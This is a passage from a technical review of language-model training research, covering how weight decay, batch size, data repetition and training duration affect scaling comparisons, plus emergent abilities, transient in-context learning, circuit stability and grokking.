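The best weight decay for the two largest models was 32 times the standard value. With these settings, the loss fell at every increase in size, and the four results fitted the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The best loss under the standard recipe was 3.75. The overfitting of the larger model was thus a consequence of the recipe, and the same model on the same text did best of all once the recipe suited it. The 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss for which the standard recipe would have needed about twice as much text.

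Tuning one model size and copying its settings to the others did not work. When the team gave every model the weight decay that was best for the smallest one (0.8) and retuned the other settings, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. When it trained every model for 16 epochs, the gains from size levelled off much sooner. Either mistake would make a larger model look worse than it is.

Weight decay rose fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the regularization needed rose by less. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the best learning rate was lower for the large models. At the peak learning rate, that product was 0.0024 for the smallest model, 0.0048 for the next and 0.0032 for the two largest. For training on fresh text, the rule from Bergsma and colleagues would have roughly halved the product between the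 smallest and largest of these runs.

Kim and colleagues repeated the search with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens. Larger models needed more weight decay and fewer epochs, while more text had the opposite effect. When parameters and text grew in proportion, the best weight decay stayed around 0.8 and the best number of epochs around 16. The best settings therefore seem to depend on unique tokens per parameter rather than parameter count, which is why a setting copied to a larger model on the same text fails.

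#### Limits of the fitted curve

The evidence that loss fell at each size is much stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The curve has three free constants and was fitted to only four points, although repeating the runs with three random seeds changed the estimated limit by at most 0.02.

The exponent also depends on whether N includes embeddings. Without them, the published shapes give about 23 million parameters for the smallest model and about 900 million for the largest, a 40-fold range instead of a ninefold one. With the same limit of 3.43, an exponent of roughly 0.6 would fit those counts.

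The 1.4-billion-parameter model also has fewer layers than the 600-million-parameter one, which could have contributed to its poor result under the standard recipe. The difference in depth does not weaken the conclusion about weight decay, because each model had the same shape in both recipes.

#### Several models instead of a larger one

Kim and colleagues also trained several models of the same size from different random starting points and averaged their output scores, which is called *ensembling*. Two models with 300 million parameters did better together than one with 600 million. The estimated limit for an ensemble of many 300-million-parameter models was 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of any size. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay, so that it overfit more, lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27.

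These gains were possible without a large final model. Eight 300-million-parameter models generated new text, and one fresh model of the same size was trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text alone. Repeated passes over the original text had therefore not found the best solution available to a model of this size, so the loss of 3.57 did not measure its capacity.

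Lower loss also came with better answers to multiple-choice questions. On three sets of questions that the team did not use until it had chosen its recipes, the best ensemble scored about 9% higher on average than the best model trained without extra regularisation.

### Batch size and the order of the text

Kim and colleagues did not fully tune their recipe. They chose a batch size of 64 passages in a single-epoch test and used it for every later run, and they kept the passages in the same order in every epoch. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, varied both batch size and passage order, training models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters (including embeddings) on 1 billion unique tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs.

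All three models had the lowest loss with batches of about 64 passages of 4,096 tokens each. Public models of similar size have typically used 512 to 2,048 passages per batch. For the amount of computation used in the best 1.5-billion-parameter run, two published formulas for fresh text give optimal batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as the one that worked best.

| Model | U/N | Best loss, batch of 512 | Best loss, batch of 64 | Best epochs, batch of 64 | Best epochs after further changes |
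|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153M | 6.5 | 3.416 | 3.332 | 112 | 240 |
| 474M | 2.1 | 3.136 | 3.093 | 32 | 80 |
| 1.5B | 0.67 | 3.124 | 2.977 | 20 | 32 |

The apparent benefit of extra parameters depends on the batch size. Going from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.116 with 64 passages per batch, but by only 0.012 with 512. A team that used a conventional batch size would have found that tripling the number of parameters barely helped, even after tuning weight decay.

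Min compared training loss with loss on new text to find out why. Late in training, the run with 512 passages per batch had a lower training loss than the run with 64 but a higher loss on new text, which indicates overfitting. Each batch gives only an estimate of the best correction to the weights, and estimates from small batches are noisier. Min suggests that this noise makes it harder to memorise passages. Below 64 passages, the larger number of steps made memorisation easier, and a batch of 16 gave a lower training loss but a higher loss on new text than a batch of 64.

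At the best batch size, weight decay mattered much less. The value of 0.3 that Min selected after one epoch remained the best until the loss stopped improving. This is consistent with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose models of similar size had about a fifth as much unique text per parameter. Min also found that weight decay mattered with large batches and when text was scarcer.

The order of the text also affected the loss. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 64 passages per batch, the best loss was 3.011 with the same order in every epoch and 2.977 when Min shuffled the passages between epochs. Cutting the documents into new passages for each epoch lowered the loss slightly further, to 2.971. The gains were larger with 512 passages per batch, where the loss fell from 3.205 to 3.124 and then to 3.064. Using one embedding table for both input and output, with weight decay on it,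 lowered the best loss with 64 passages per batch to 2.946.

These changes also moved the point at which further epochs cause overfitting, so that point isn't fixed even for one model on one dataset. For the smallest model, the best number of epochs rose from 40 with a batch size of 512 to 112 with a batch size of 64, and then to 240 with the altered recipe.

The smaller models in the table could use more epochs, but they also had more data per parameter. Every model had the same billion unique tokens, so the smallest had ten times as many per parameter as the largest. Together, the two studies suggest that this ratio, rather than size, explains the difference. With the passages in a fixed order, Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model did best at 16 epochs, as did the 300-million-parameter model of Kim and colleagues. Min's model was five times as large, but both had 0.67 unique tokens per parameter.

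Small batches slow training because they require more sequential steps. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion unique tokens until it neared its best loss could take more than 20 years. This estimate extrapolates from a fit to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, but it explains why a developer with a deadline may prefer a larger batch and accept a higher loss.

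### Repetition inside a corpus

Large text collections contain duplicates even after developers try to remove them, so some documents repeat many times in a run that nominally makes a single pass. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm from such duplicates. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text. In every run with duplicates, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the remaining 10% came from a smaller pool that the model processed k times. The size of that pool is

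pool = 0.1 × D/k

Raising k therefore concentrates the same number of repeated tokens on fewer documents, while the total computation stays fixed.

The harm was greatest at intermediate values of k, where the loss peaked at between 1.0% and 4.2% above that of a run without repeats. When k is small, the pool is large and its tokens are nearly as useful as fresh ones. When k is very large, the pool is so small that memorising it takes little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can memorise a substantial amount of text, and it predicts other text less well. The team found the same peak in a simple linear regression where the learner could observe only some of the relevant variables, so the effect does not depend on the transformer design.

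A difference of a few per cent in loss corresponds to a lot of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues used a curve fitted to runs without repeats to calculate how much computation would have reached the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, the worst setting wasted 19% of the computation for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the waste would have been about 10%, their share of the training tokens, so the rest is due to the repeats harming the model. The percentages are rough because the curve has three constants and was fitted to six runs, but the peak appears in the measured losses.

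The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to parameter count. It was about 1,400 for the 34-million-parameter model, with a pool of about 50,000 tokens, and about 155 for the 344-million-parameter model, with a pool of about 4.5 million. To separate the effect of size from that of tokens per parameter, the team also varied the ratio from 5 to 80, although it ran the largest models at only some of these values. The most harmful number of repeats hardly changed with the ratio. It therefore depends on parameter count, or something that grows with it such as depth or width, unlike the best number of epochs in the experiments on whole datasets.

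This separation improved on an earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues, which found a similar peak. According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, that study trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the small models were heavily overtrained and the large ones were undertrained.

Small models are a poor guide to which duplicates a developer should remove. A document that appears 150 times is near the worst case for the largest model in the experiment but far below it for the smallest. Extrapolating the fit gives a worst case of about 8 repeats for a 7-billion-parameter model. For models above roughly 60 billion parameters, it gives less than one repeat, which is meaningless, so the trend must change before that size.

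### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

A developer who has little text in one language or subject usually mixes it with plentiful text of another kind, so that only the scarce part repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs. In their main series, the scarce text was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German and the plentiful text was English. The models had 101 to 805 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The number of passes over the German text is

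passes = German share of the training tokens × D / unique German tokens

With 50 million unique tokens, a run of 10 billion tokens that is 10% German makes 20 passes.

When the German share was too high, the loss on new German text first fell and then rose. It began to rise after about the same number of passes over the German data, whether those passes came from a smaller dataset, a larger German share or a longer run. The best number of passes grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, well above the four that developers often treat as the limit for repeating a whole dataset. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the fresh English text, which provides new information throughout training and discourages memorisation.

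Larger models overfitted sooner. When 100 million German tokens made up 20% of the mixture, the loss of the larger models fell and then rose, while the smallest models levelled off or were still improving. The larger models still reached a lower minimum in every case. At every training length, they also had the best result across all German shares. Overfitting sooner therefore did not make a larger model the worse choice, provided the team could choose the mixture or stop training in time.

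The best share of repeated data depended strongly on model size. For the dataset of 50 million German tokens, it fell from 9.5% for the model with 101 million parameters to 1.9% for the one with 539 million. If those figures are for full-length runs, both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text, because the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens in total. Using the 9.5% share for the larger model would mean about 100 passes.

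The best choice of dataset can also change with the length of the run. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages with an automatic quality filter and used the best-scoring pages as the scarce text. Keeping the top 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, so a short test would have led to a stricter filter than the full run needed. After that, keeping the top 10% did better, because the larger selection repeated less often. At 30 billion tokens, the top 10% gave a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%, which contained only 26 million tokens.

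### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A *masked diffusion* model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it generates text by filling in a blank passage over several steps. Its loss is weighted to give an upper limit on the loss for the whole passage, so researchers can compare it with an autoregressive model's loss.

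Earlier studies found that, with a single epoch of training, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that those studies increased computation and unique text together, so they could not tell whether diffusion needed more computation or more unique text. For their own experiments, they trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs.

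The ranking changed with the number of epochs. Autoregressive models were ahead near the compute-optimal budget for a single epoch, but they soon stopped improving and began to overfit. On 100 million unique tokens, the best diffusion model, trained for 500 epochs, had a lower loss than the best autoregressive model, trained for 50. The team fitted the effective-data formula to its diffusion models and got an R* of about 500, compared with the value of about 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated for autoregressive models. R* describes only how quickly repeated data loses value within one kind of model, so the two kinds may learn different amounts from a token on the first pass.

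Random masking may explain diffusion models' advantage on repeated data. A diffusion model has to predict different missing tokens each time it processes a passage, so each epoch gives it partly new prediction tasks, whereas an autoregressive model has to predict the same tokens in the same order. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the training passages for autoregressive models too, and concluded that training on many token orders accounts for much of diffusion's advantage.

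Huang and colleagues object that the autoregressive models' settings were not tuned for each run. Every model, regardless of size or number of epochs, used a weight decay of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 256 passages of 2,048 tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues took these settings from Muennighoff and colleagues and argue that they favour autoregressive models because they were originally chosen for that kind of model.

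The objection is stronger than the reply, because the settings suited autoregressive models in general but not necessarily those that repeat a small dataset dozens of times. Kim and colleagues saw large autoregressive models overfit with the same weight decay of 0.1, and the batch contains twice as many tokens as the best one in Min's experiments. Better tuning would probably have let the autoregressive models train for more epochs and reach a lower loss. It might also have helped diffusion, so the true size of diffusion's advantage is unknown. Diffusion's ability to keep learning for hundreds of epochs is better established, since it did so with settings that weren't chosen for it.

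### Small-model findings at risk

Comparisons between model sizes are most likely to mislead when every model trains repeatedly on a small dataset with the same settings. Feng and Frank's child-speech experiments are an example. With 3.2 million words, their larger model had about 0.035 unique words per parameter, roughly a quarter of the ratio in Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, and it trained for 20 epochs. Its poor results against the 5-gram model on less text may partly reflect the settings rather than its size. The same doubt applies to BabyLM entries that train for ten epochs, if a team changes the model size without retuning weight decay and batch size.

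Advice on how to use extra computation is also uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, once all the unique text has been used, more epochs help more than extra parameters. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's rule suggests, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the suggested size. But they did not retune weight decay for each size, and the later experiments show that this puts large models at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues did not limit computation, so their results do not show that the advice is wrong. Settling the question would require comparing the two model sizes at equal computation, with both models tuned.

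A ranking of methods at one level of repetition may not hold at a higher or lower one. Diffusion's lead at 500 epochs is weak evidence that it would lead in a model trained with its best sources repeated four times, and latent feedback was worthwhile only with enough unique tokens per parameter. Some behaviours of small networks also appear only after many passes over the data, including *grokking*, a sudden improvement on new examples long after the network has learned its training examples.

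Tukenov's Kazakh models processed each token once, so repetition cannot explain their results. Runs with up to four epochs and at least 12.5 unique tokens per parameter are fairly safe from overfitting, since Huang and colleagues saw none in that range. But these limits apply to datasets in which every document is repeated equally often. In a corpus with duplicates, a few documents may repeat hundreds of times while the average stays close to one. The most harmful number of repeats also changes with model size.

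## Training duration

A training run can be longer because the model makes more passes over the same text or because it trains on more text. Researchers can also measure duration by the number of weight updates or by how far the loss has fallen. To compare a small model with a large one at the same point in training, they have to choose one of these measures, and the choice can change the conclusion.

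### Steps, tokens and loss

Training duration can mean the number of optimizer steps or the number of training tokens, D. It can also mean the loss a model has reached, in which case two models are equally far along when they predict new text equally well.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose the loss follows the basic scaling law with

loss = 2 + 0.4/n^(1/3) + 0.4/t^(1/3)

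where n is the parameter count in hundreds of millions and t is the number of training tokens in billions. A model with 100 million parameters trains for 16,000 steps on batches of 500,000 tokens, or 8 billion tokens, and reaches a loss of 2.60. A model with 800 million parameters uses batches of 1 million tokens. The table shows three places to stop the larger model for a comparison.

| Model | Steps | Tokens | D/N | Loss |
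|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100M, at the end of training | 16,000 | 8 billion | 80 | 2.60 |
| 800M, same steps | 16,000 | 16 billion | 20 | 2.36 |
| 800M, same tokens | 8,000 | 8 billion | 10 | 2.40 |
| 800M, same loss | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1.25 | 2.60 |

At the same loss, the larger model has taken a sixteenth of the steps and has 64 times fewer tokens per parameter.

Model families differ in which measures of training duration they hold constant. Every Pythia model used the same batch size, so comparisons within the family cannot separate the effect of steps from that of tokens. Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all processed 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them unique, but took different numbers of steps because their batch sizes differed.

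### More data and more steps

Experiments that vary the amount of data have a similar problem, because a researcher who increases the unique tokens U must also increase the steps or the batch size, or reduce the number of epochs R.

Feng and Frank trained their child-speech models for 20 epochs on every dataset, so at the same batch size the largest dataset in their main series would have needed about 128 times as many steps as the smallest. The improvement across the series comes from both the additional text and the additional steps. They point this out, call the comparison "fixed-recipe scaling", and do not treat the results as compute-optimal.

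They also tested eight combinations of learning rate, regularisation and training length on datasets of 100,000 to 1.6 million words. The combination with 40 epochs and the strongest regularisation was the best in 14 of 20 cases, and the original recipe was never the best. With tuned settings, the neural models overtook the 5-gram model on real child speech at 400,000 to 800,000 words, instead of 800,000 to 1.6 million. The best recipe changed both the duration and the regularisation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from longer training.

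Feng and Frank normally used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate set of text. When they used the larger model's final checkpoint instead, the crossover on real speech rose to between 1.6 and 3.2 million words under one of their two scoring methods and did not change under the other.

### Comparison at equal loss

Comparing models at equal loss avoids the choice between steps and tokens. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared saved checkpoints of six OPT models this way in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*. They measured *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so it ranks models in the same order.

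One study tracked how language models of different sizes predicted individual tokens during training. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on a token after the first 10% of training, larger models had too. Most of these tokens were prepositions, punctuation and other tokens with little content. On some other tokens, the small model got worse as training continued, while larger models got worse and then recovered.

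When the team plotted these results against overall perplexity instead of computation, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. Perplexity also predicted how well the models did on 74 multiple-choice tasks, whatever their size. Xia and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. If so, large models do better mainly because they get further in that order.

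### Emergent abilities

Comparing models at equal loss changes the interpretation of *emergent abilities*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. If they exist, researchers cannot predict them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that abilities seem to appear suddenly because researchers score answers as entirely right or wrong. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The score stays near zero and then jumps, even though the model's accuracy on each token improves steadily.

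Another objection is that model size is the wrong variable. Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively, and tested checkpoints on six English and six Chinese tasks. By the end, the smallest model had been trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter and the largest on 78. All three models' task scores fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss.

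On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, models of all three sizes scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The team therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models lack at higher loss but have at lower loss.

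A loss threshold can look like a size threshold if every model trains on the same number of tokens. Suppose an ability appears once the loss falls to 2.5 in the invented example. With 1 billion training tokens, the data penalty is 0.4, so the size penalty must fall to 0.1, which requires 6.4 billion parameters. With 8 billion tokens, a model needs about 240 million parameters, and with 64 billion tokens it needs 100 million. A claim that an ability appears at a particular size therefore applies only to a particular amount of training.

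To test the scoring objection, the team measured MMLU and C-Eval in two ways that give partial credit. One was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it did not get better than 0.75, the score for giving every option the same probability. Both measures showed real improvement only below the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump on these two exams. However, the team did not report such measures for GSM8K, where a model has to produce the whole answer and the objection to all-or-nothing scoring is strongest. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that better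 measures reduce irregular scaling on many tasks but do not eliminate it.

The evidence for a threshold that doesn't depend on model size comes mainly from these three runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Those models followed common curves on the other eight tasks, but all stayed near chance on the four threshold tasks. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it does not carry over to other model families.

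### The same loss on different data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how widely the match between loss and ability holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own training runs and from public models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The relation between the two losses depended substantially on the training data, but barely on model size, depth, width, context length or learning rate.

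Their own runs included Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the preceding text. The table shows results for models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is general web text, and Pile UC is a mixed collection called the Pile with copyrighted material removed.

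| Training text | Model | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Pile UC | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| Pile UC | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

The models trained on Pile UC had the lowest average loss on general text but did much worse on the test answers than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Picking the dataset with the lowest loss would have been a mistake for these tests.

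The two designs gave similar results when trained on the same text. On FineWeb-Edu, both reached a loss of 2.90 on new text from the same source, but Mamba's average loss on test answers was 0.16 lower. A pair of slightly smaller models differed in the same direction by 0.18, so the design probably has a small effect. The effect of the training text was much larger, at 0.6 to 0.9.

"Equal capabilities" overstates these results, because the team measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on the harder ARC science questions, yet its loss on them still fitted the predicted curve. The team also trained its own models to only about 20 tokens per parameter, and its evidence on heavily overtrained models comes only from public models such as Pythia.

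Mayilvahanan and colleagues identify some possible exceptions. Public models that use one embedding table for both input and output did not follow the curves of the team's own models, though the team did not test whether the shared table was the cause. They also cite Saunshi and colleagues, who built a deep model in stages by copying layers from a shallower one and found a markedly different relation between perplexity and accuracy. Removing near-duplicates from the Pile shifted the curve slightly, so the two versions of the Pythia suite may not match exactly at equal loss.

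Du and colleagues noticed another exception in Meta's published results for LLaMA. During the first 10% of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that smoothing of the published curves caused this, but they could not confirm it without the checkpoints. They also point out that two models with the same loss before fine-tuning can perform differently afterward.

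### In-context learning that disappears

An ability can also disappear while the loss keeps falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case for *in-context learning*, which means using examples in the input to solve a new task without changing the weights.

They trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images, followed by one that the model had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last one, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the pairs in its weights. To find out which strategy a model used, the team replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random. Stored pairs no longer helped, so only a model that used the examples could do better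 than 50%.

Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had earlier stopped the same kind of run after 500,000 steps, before the peak. The new runs continued for up to 50 million steps. A researcher who stopped before the peak would have concluded that in-context learning would persist.

The team then varied the model, the data and the training recipe:

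| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Greater width | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More kinds of character | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images of each character | Higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower decline |
| Some characters far more common than others | Never appeared |
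| Moderate L2 regularisation | No decline within the length of the runs |
| Very strong L2 regularisation | Decline returned |

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, was the most reliable way to prevent in-context learning from disappearing, but models with enough of it to prevent this stored few or no pairs in their weights. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from the examples requires smaller weights than storing the pairs. They describe the disappearance as roughly the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

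#### What replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) explained part of the mechanism in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a simpler model, a transformer with two layers and no feed-forward blocks. Each input had two labelled images and a third to label. The strategy that eventually took over used image-label pairs stored in the model's weights, but only to choose between the two labels in the input, so it failed if the correct label was missing.

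Both strategies used the same parts of the second layer, which finds a label in the input and copies it to the output, but they differed in the first layer. During the in-context phase, the first layer's *attention heads*, the separate units within an attention block, passed information from each image to the label after it. Later, each position attended mainly to itself. Experiments combining weights from different checkpoints confirmed this. Fixing the first layer at a given checkpoint stopped the model's behaviour from changing after that checkpoint. Using the second layer from the end of training made little difference at any point after the early jump.

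In-context learning faded in this model because the training task slightly favoured the mixed strategy. The image to label was normally another drawing of a character shown in the examples. When the same drawing appeared in both places, the mixed strategy lost its advantage and in-context learning persisted. Changing either the data or the recipe can therefore prevent the fading.

#### Evidence from large models

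In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had documented this disappearance in large language models. They had not tested any, but they saw the same decline when they replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA models. Ordinary text has many different words, a few of them very common, and both features slowed the decline in their experiments. Many developers also use weight decay, which has a similar effect to L2 regularisation. These are plausible reasons why large models might keep the ability, but neither study trained a model on ordinary text. The risk would be greatest in small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, and developers could detect the decline by testing in-context learning throughout training.

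### Ordinary variation between checkpoints

Test scores fluctuate during training, so the choice of when to measure a model can matter even when no ability is fading. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on the harder ARC questions varied by 1.7% within the last 30 checkpoints of training. If two methods differ by less than that, their ranking could reverse at a different checkpoint.

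The team also trained 20 more models of that size, changing only the initial weights or the order of the data. Tests whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between checkpoints of one run. Researchers can therefore estimate the variation between runs from the last few checkpoints of one run, without training more models. Averaging over checkpoints improved predictions about larger models from smaller ones.

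### Circuits that last

Some mechanisms are much more stable. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced *circuits* in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a particular task. They scored how much each connection contributed to a task, then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they disrupted all the others.

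One study tested language models of different sizes on four simple tasks, including making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". All the models except the smallest reached about the same final performance. Larger models did not generally learn the tasks with fewer training tokens. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

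The components behind these abilities also appeared after similar numbers of tokens across model sizes. *Induction heads*, which are attention heads that look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it, emerged in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens. By then, the 70-million-parameter model had processed 28 tokens per parameter and the 2.8-billion-parameter model 0.7 (counting embeddings), so tokens per parameter did not determine the timing. The heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

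Pythia models that have trained on the same number of tokens have also taken the same number of steps, so the timing in these results could depend on the number of steps as easily as on the amount of text. Pythia's developers saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 (roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens) and saved one every 2.1 billion tokens after that, so the results can't reveal differences in timing smaller than these gaps.

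The shared timing may still be consistent with the finding that abilities follow loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss after the same number of tokens, but the difference may be small this early in training. After 2 billion tokens, every model with at least 410 million parameters had processed fewer than 7 tokens per non-embedding parameter. According to the coupled scaling law, such models are limited by data rather than capacity, so their losses depend mainly on how many tokens they have processed and should be fairly close together. Nobody has tested this explanation on these tasks.

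Chance differences between runs probably do not explain the shared timing either. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in Pythia-14M runs with different random initial weights.

After the circuits formed, individual attention heads gained and lost their roles, but the algorithm stayed much the same. Heads that predict the next item in a sequence, such as the day after Thursday, weakened late in training, but performance on the related task did not decline. Tracking only those heads could have suggested that the model was losing the ability. Larger models used larger circuits, and their circuits changed less over time.

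Tigges and colleagues argue that circuits found in small models at the end of training are therefore informative about larger models and longer runs. The evidence supports this for simple tasks. But the team chose tasks that small models could already do, which makes agreement across sizes more likely, and did not trace circuits in the two largest models because of the compute required. The handwriting experiments differ because the task had two good solutions, and training gradually favoured one over the other.

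### What equal loss hides

Comparing models at equal loss shows only whether size affects ability in ways other than lowering the loss. If a small and a large model with equal loss get the same score on a test, size has no additional effect on that score. Increasing size may still be the most efficient way, or the only practical way, to reach a lower loss.

Models with equal average loss can also differ in how likely they find particular kinds of text. Xia and colleagues generated passages that a 125-million-parameter model found likely and a 30-billion-parameter model found unlikely. The passages were grammatical but often made little sense. Early in training, models of every size got better at predicting this kind of text. Later, the larger models came to find it less likely, while the smallest did not. Loss on these passages also followed overall perplexity less closely than loss on other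 generated text did.

A model can also lose an ability as its loss falls. Du and colleagues' definition of emergence assumes that performance on a task never gets worse as the loss falls, but in-context learning in the handwriting experiments does get worse. The ordinary loss doesn't show this decline, because in-context learning and the strategy that replaces it both solve the training task.

Matching the loss usually requires stopping the larger model early, and an interrupted run differs from a finished one. In the invented example, the large model would have 1.25 tokens per parameter and the small one 80. The large model's learning rate might also still be high, which makes its scores noisier. Models with more tokens per parameter lose more from rounding their weights and can be harder to fine-tune, so two models that match before deployment may behave differently afterwards. Du and colleagues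 avoided the learning-rate problem by training 28 smaller models, each with a schedule that finished at its own token count. That takes much more computation than reusing checkpoints, and it does not make the numbers of tokens per parameter equal.

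## Grokking and its competing explanations

Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in small transformers that began to get new examples right long after they had learned their training examples perfectly. Researchers have since attributed grokking to the length of training, the amount of data, the mix of data and the size of the model. These explanations are hard to compare because the experiments also differ in task, starting weights and weight decay.

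Most of the experiments use modular arithmetic. Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The model trains on some of these pairs and is tested on the rest.

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a one-layer transformer on 2,000 pairs. It learned them within about 500 steps but took about 3,500 steps to get new pairs right. Each step used the whole training set, so a step was also an epoch. With 1,500 training pairs or fewer, accuracy on new pairs stayed below 50%. With far more than 2,000, the model learned the training pairs and the new ones at almost the same time.

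### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between two circuits. One memorises the training answers, and the other applies a rule that also works for new examples. Training with weight decay minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

where α sets the strength of the decay and the weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores, which takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. Over a long run, training shifts weight to the more efficient circuit, even if the other one formed earlier.

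Grokking therefore requires that a generalising circuit exists, is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, in which training could change only how much each table counted. When all three conditions held, the loss on new examples fell late in the run. When the memorising table was more efficient, the loss on new examples never fell. When the two tables gained strength at the same speed, the loss fell without delay.

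The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Each new training example adds to what the memorising circuit has to store, but the rule stays the same. Memorising is therefore more efficient than using the rule when the training set is very small, but less efficient when it is large. The two are equally efficient at the *critical dataset size*.

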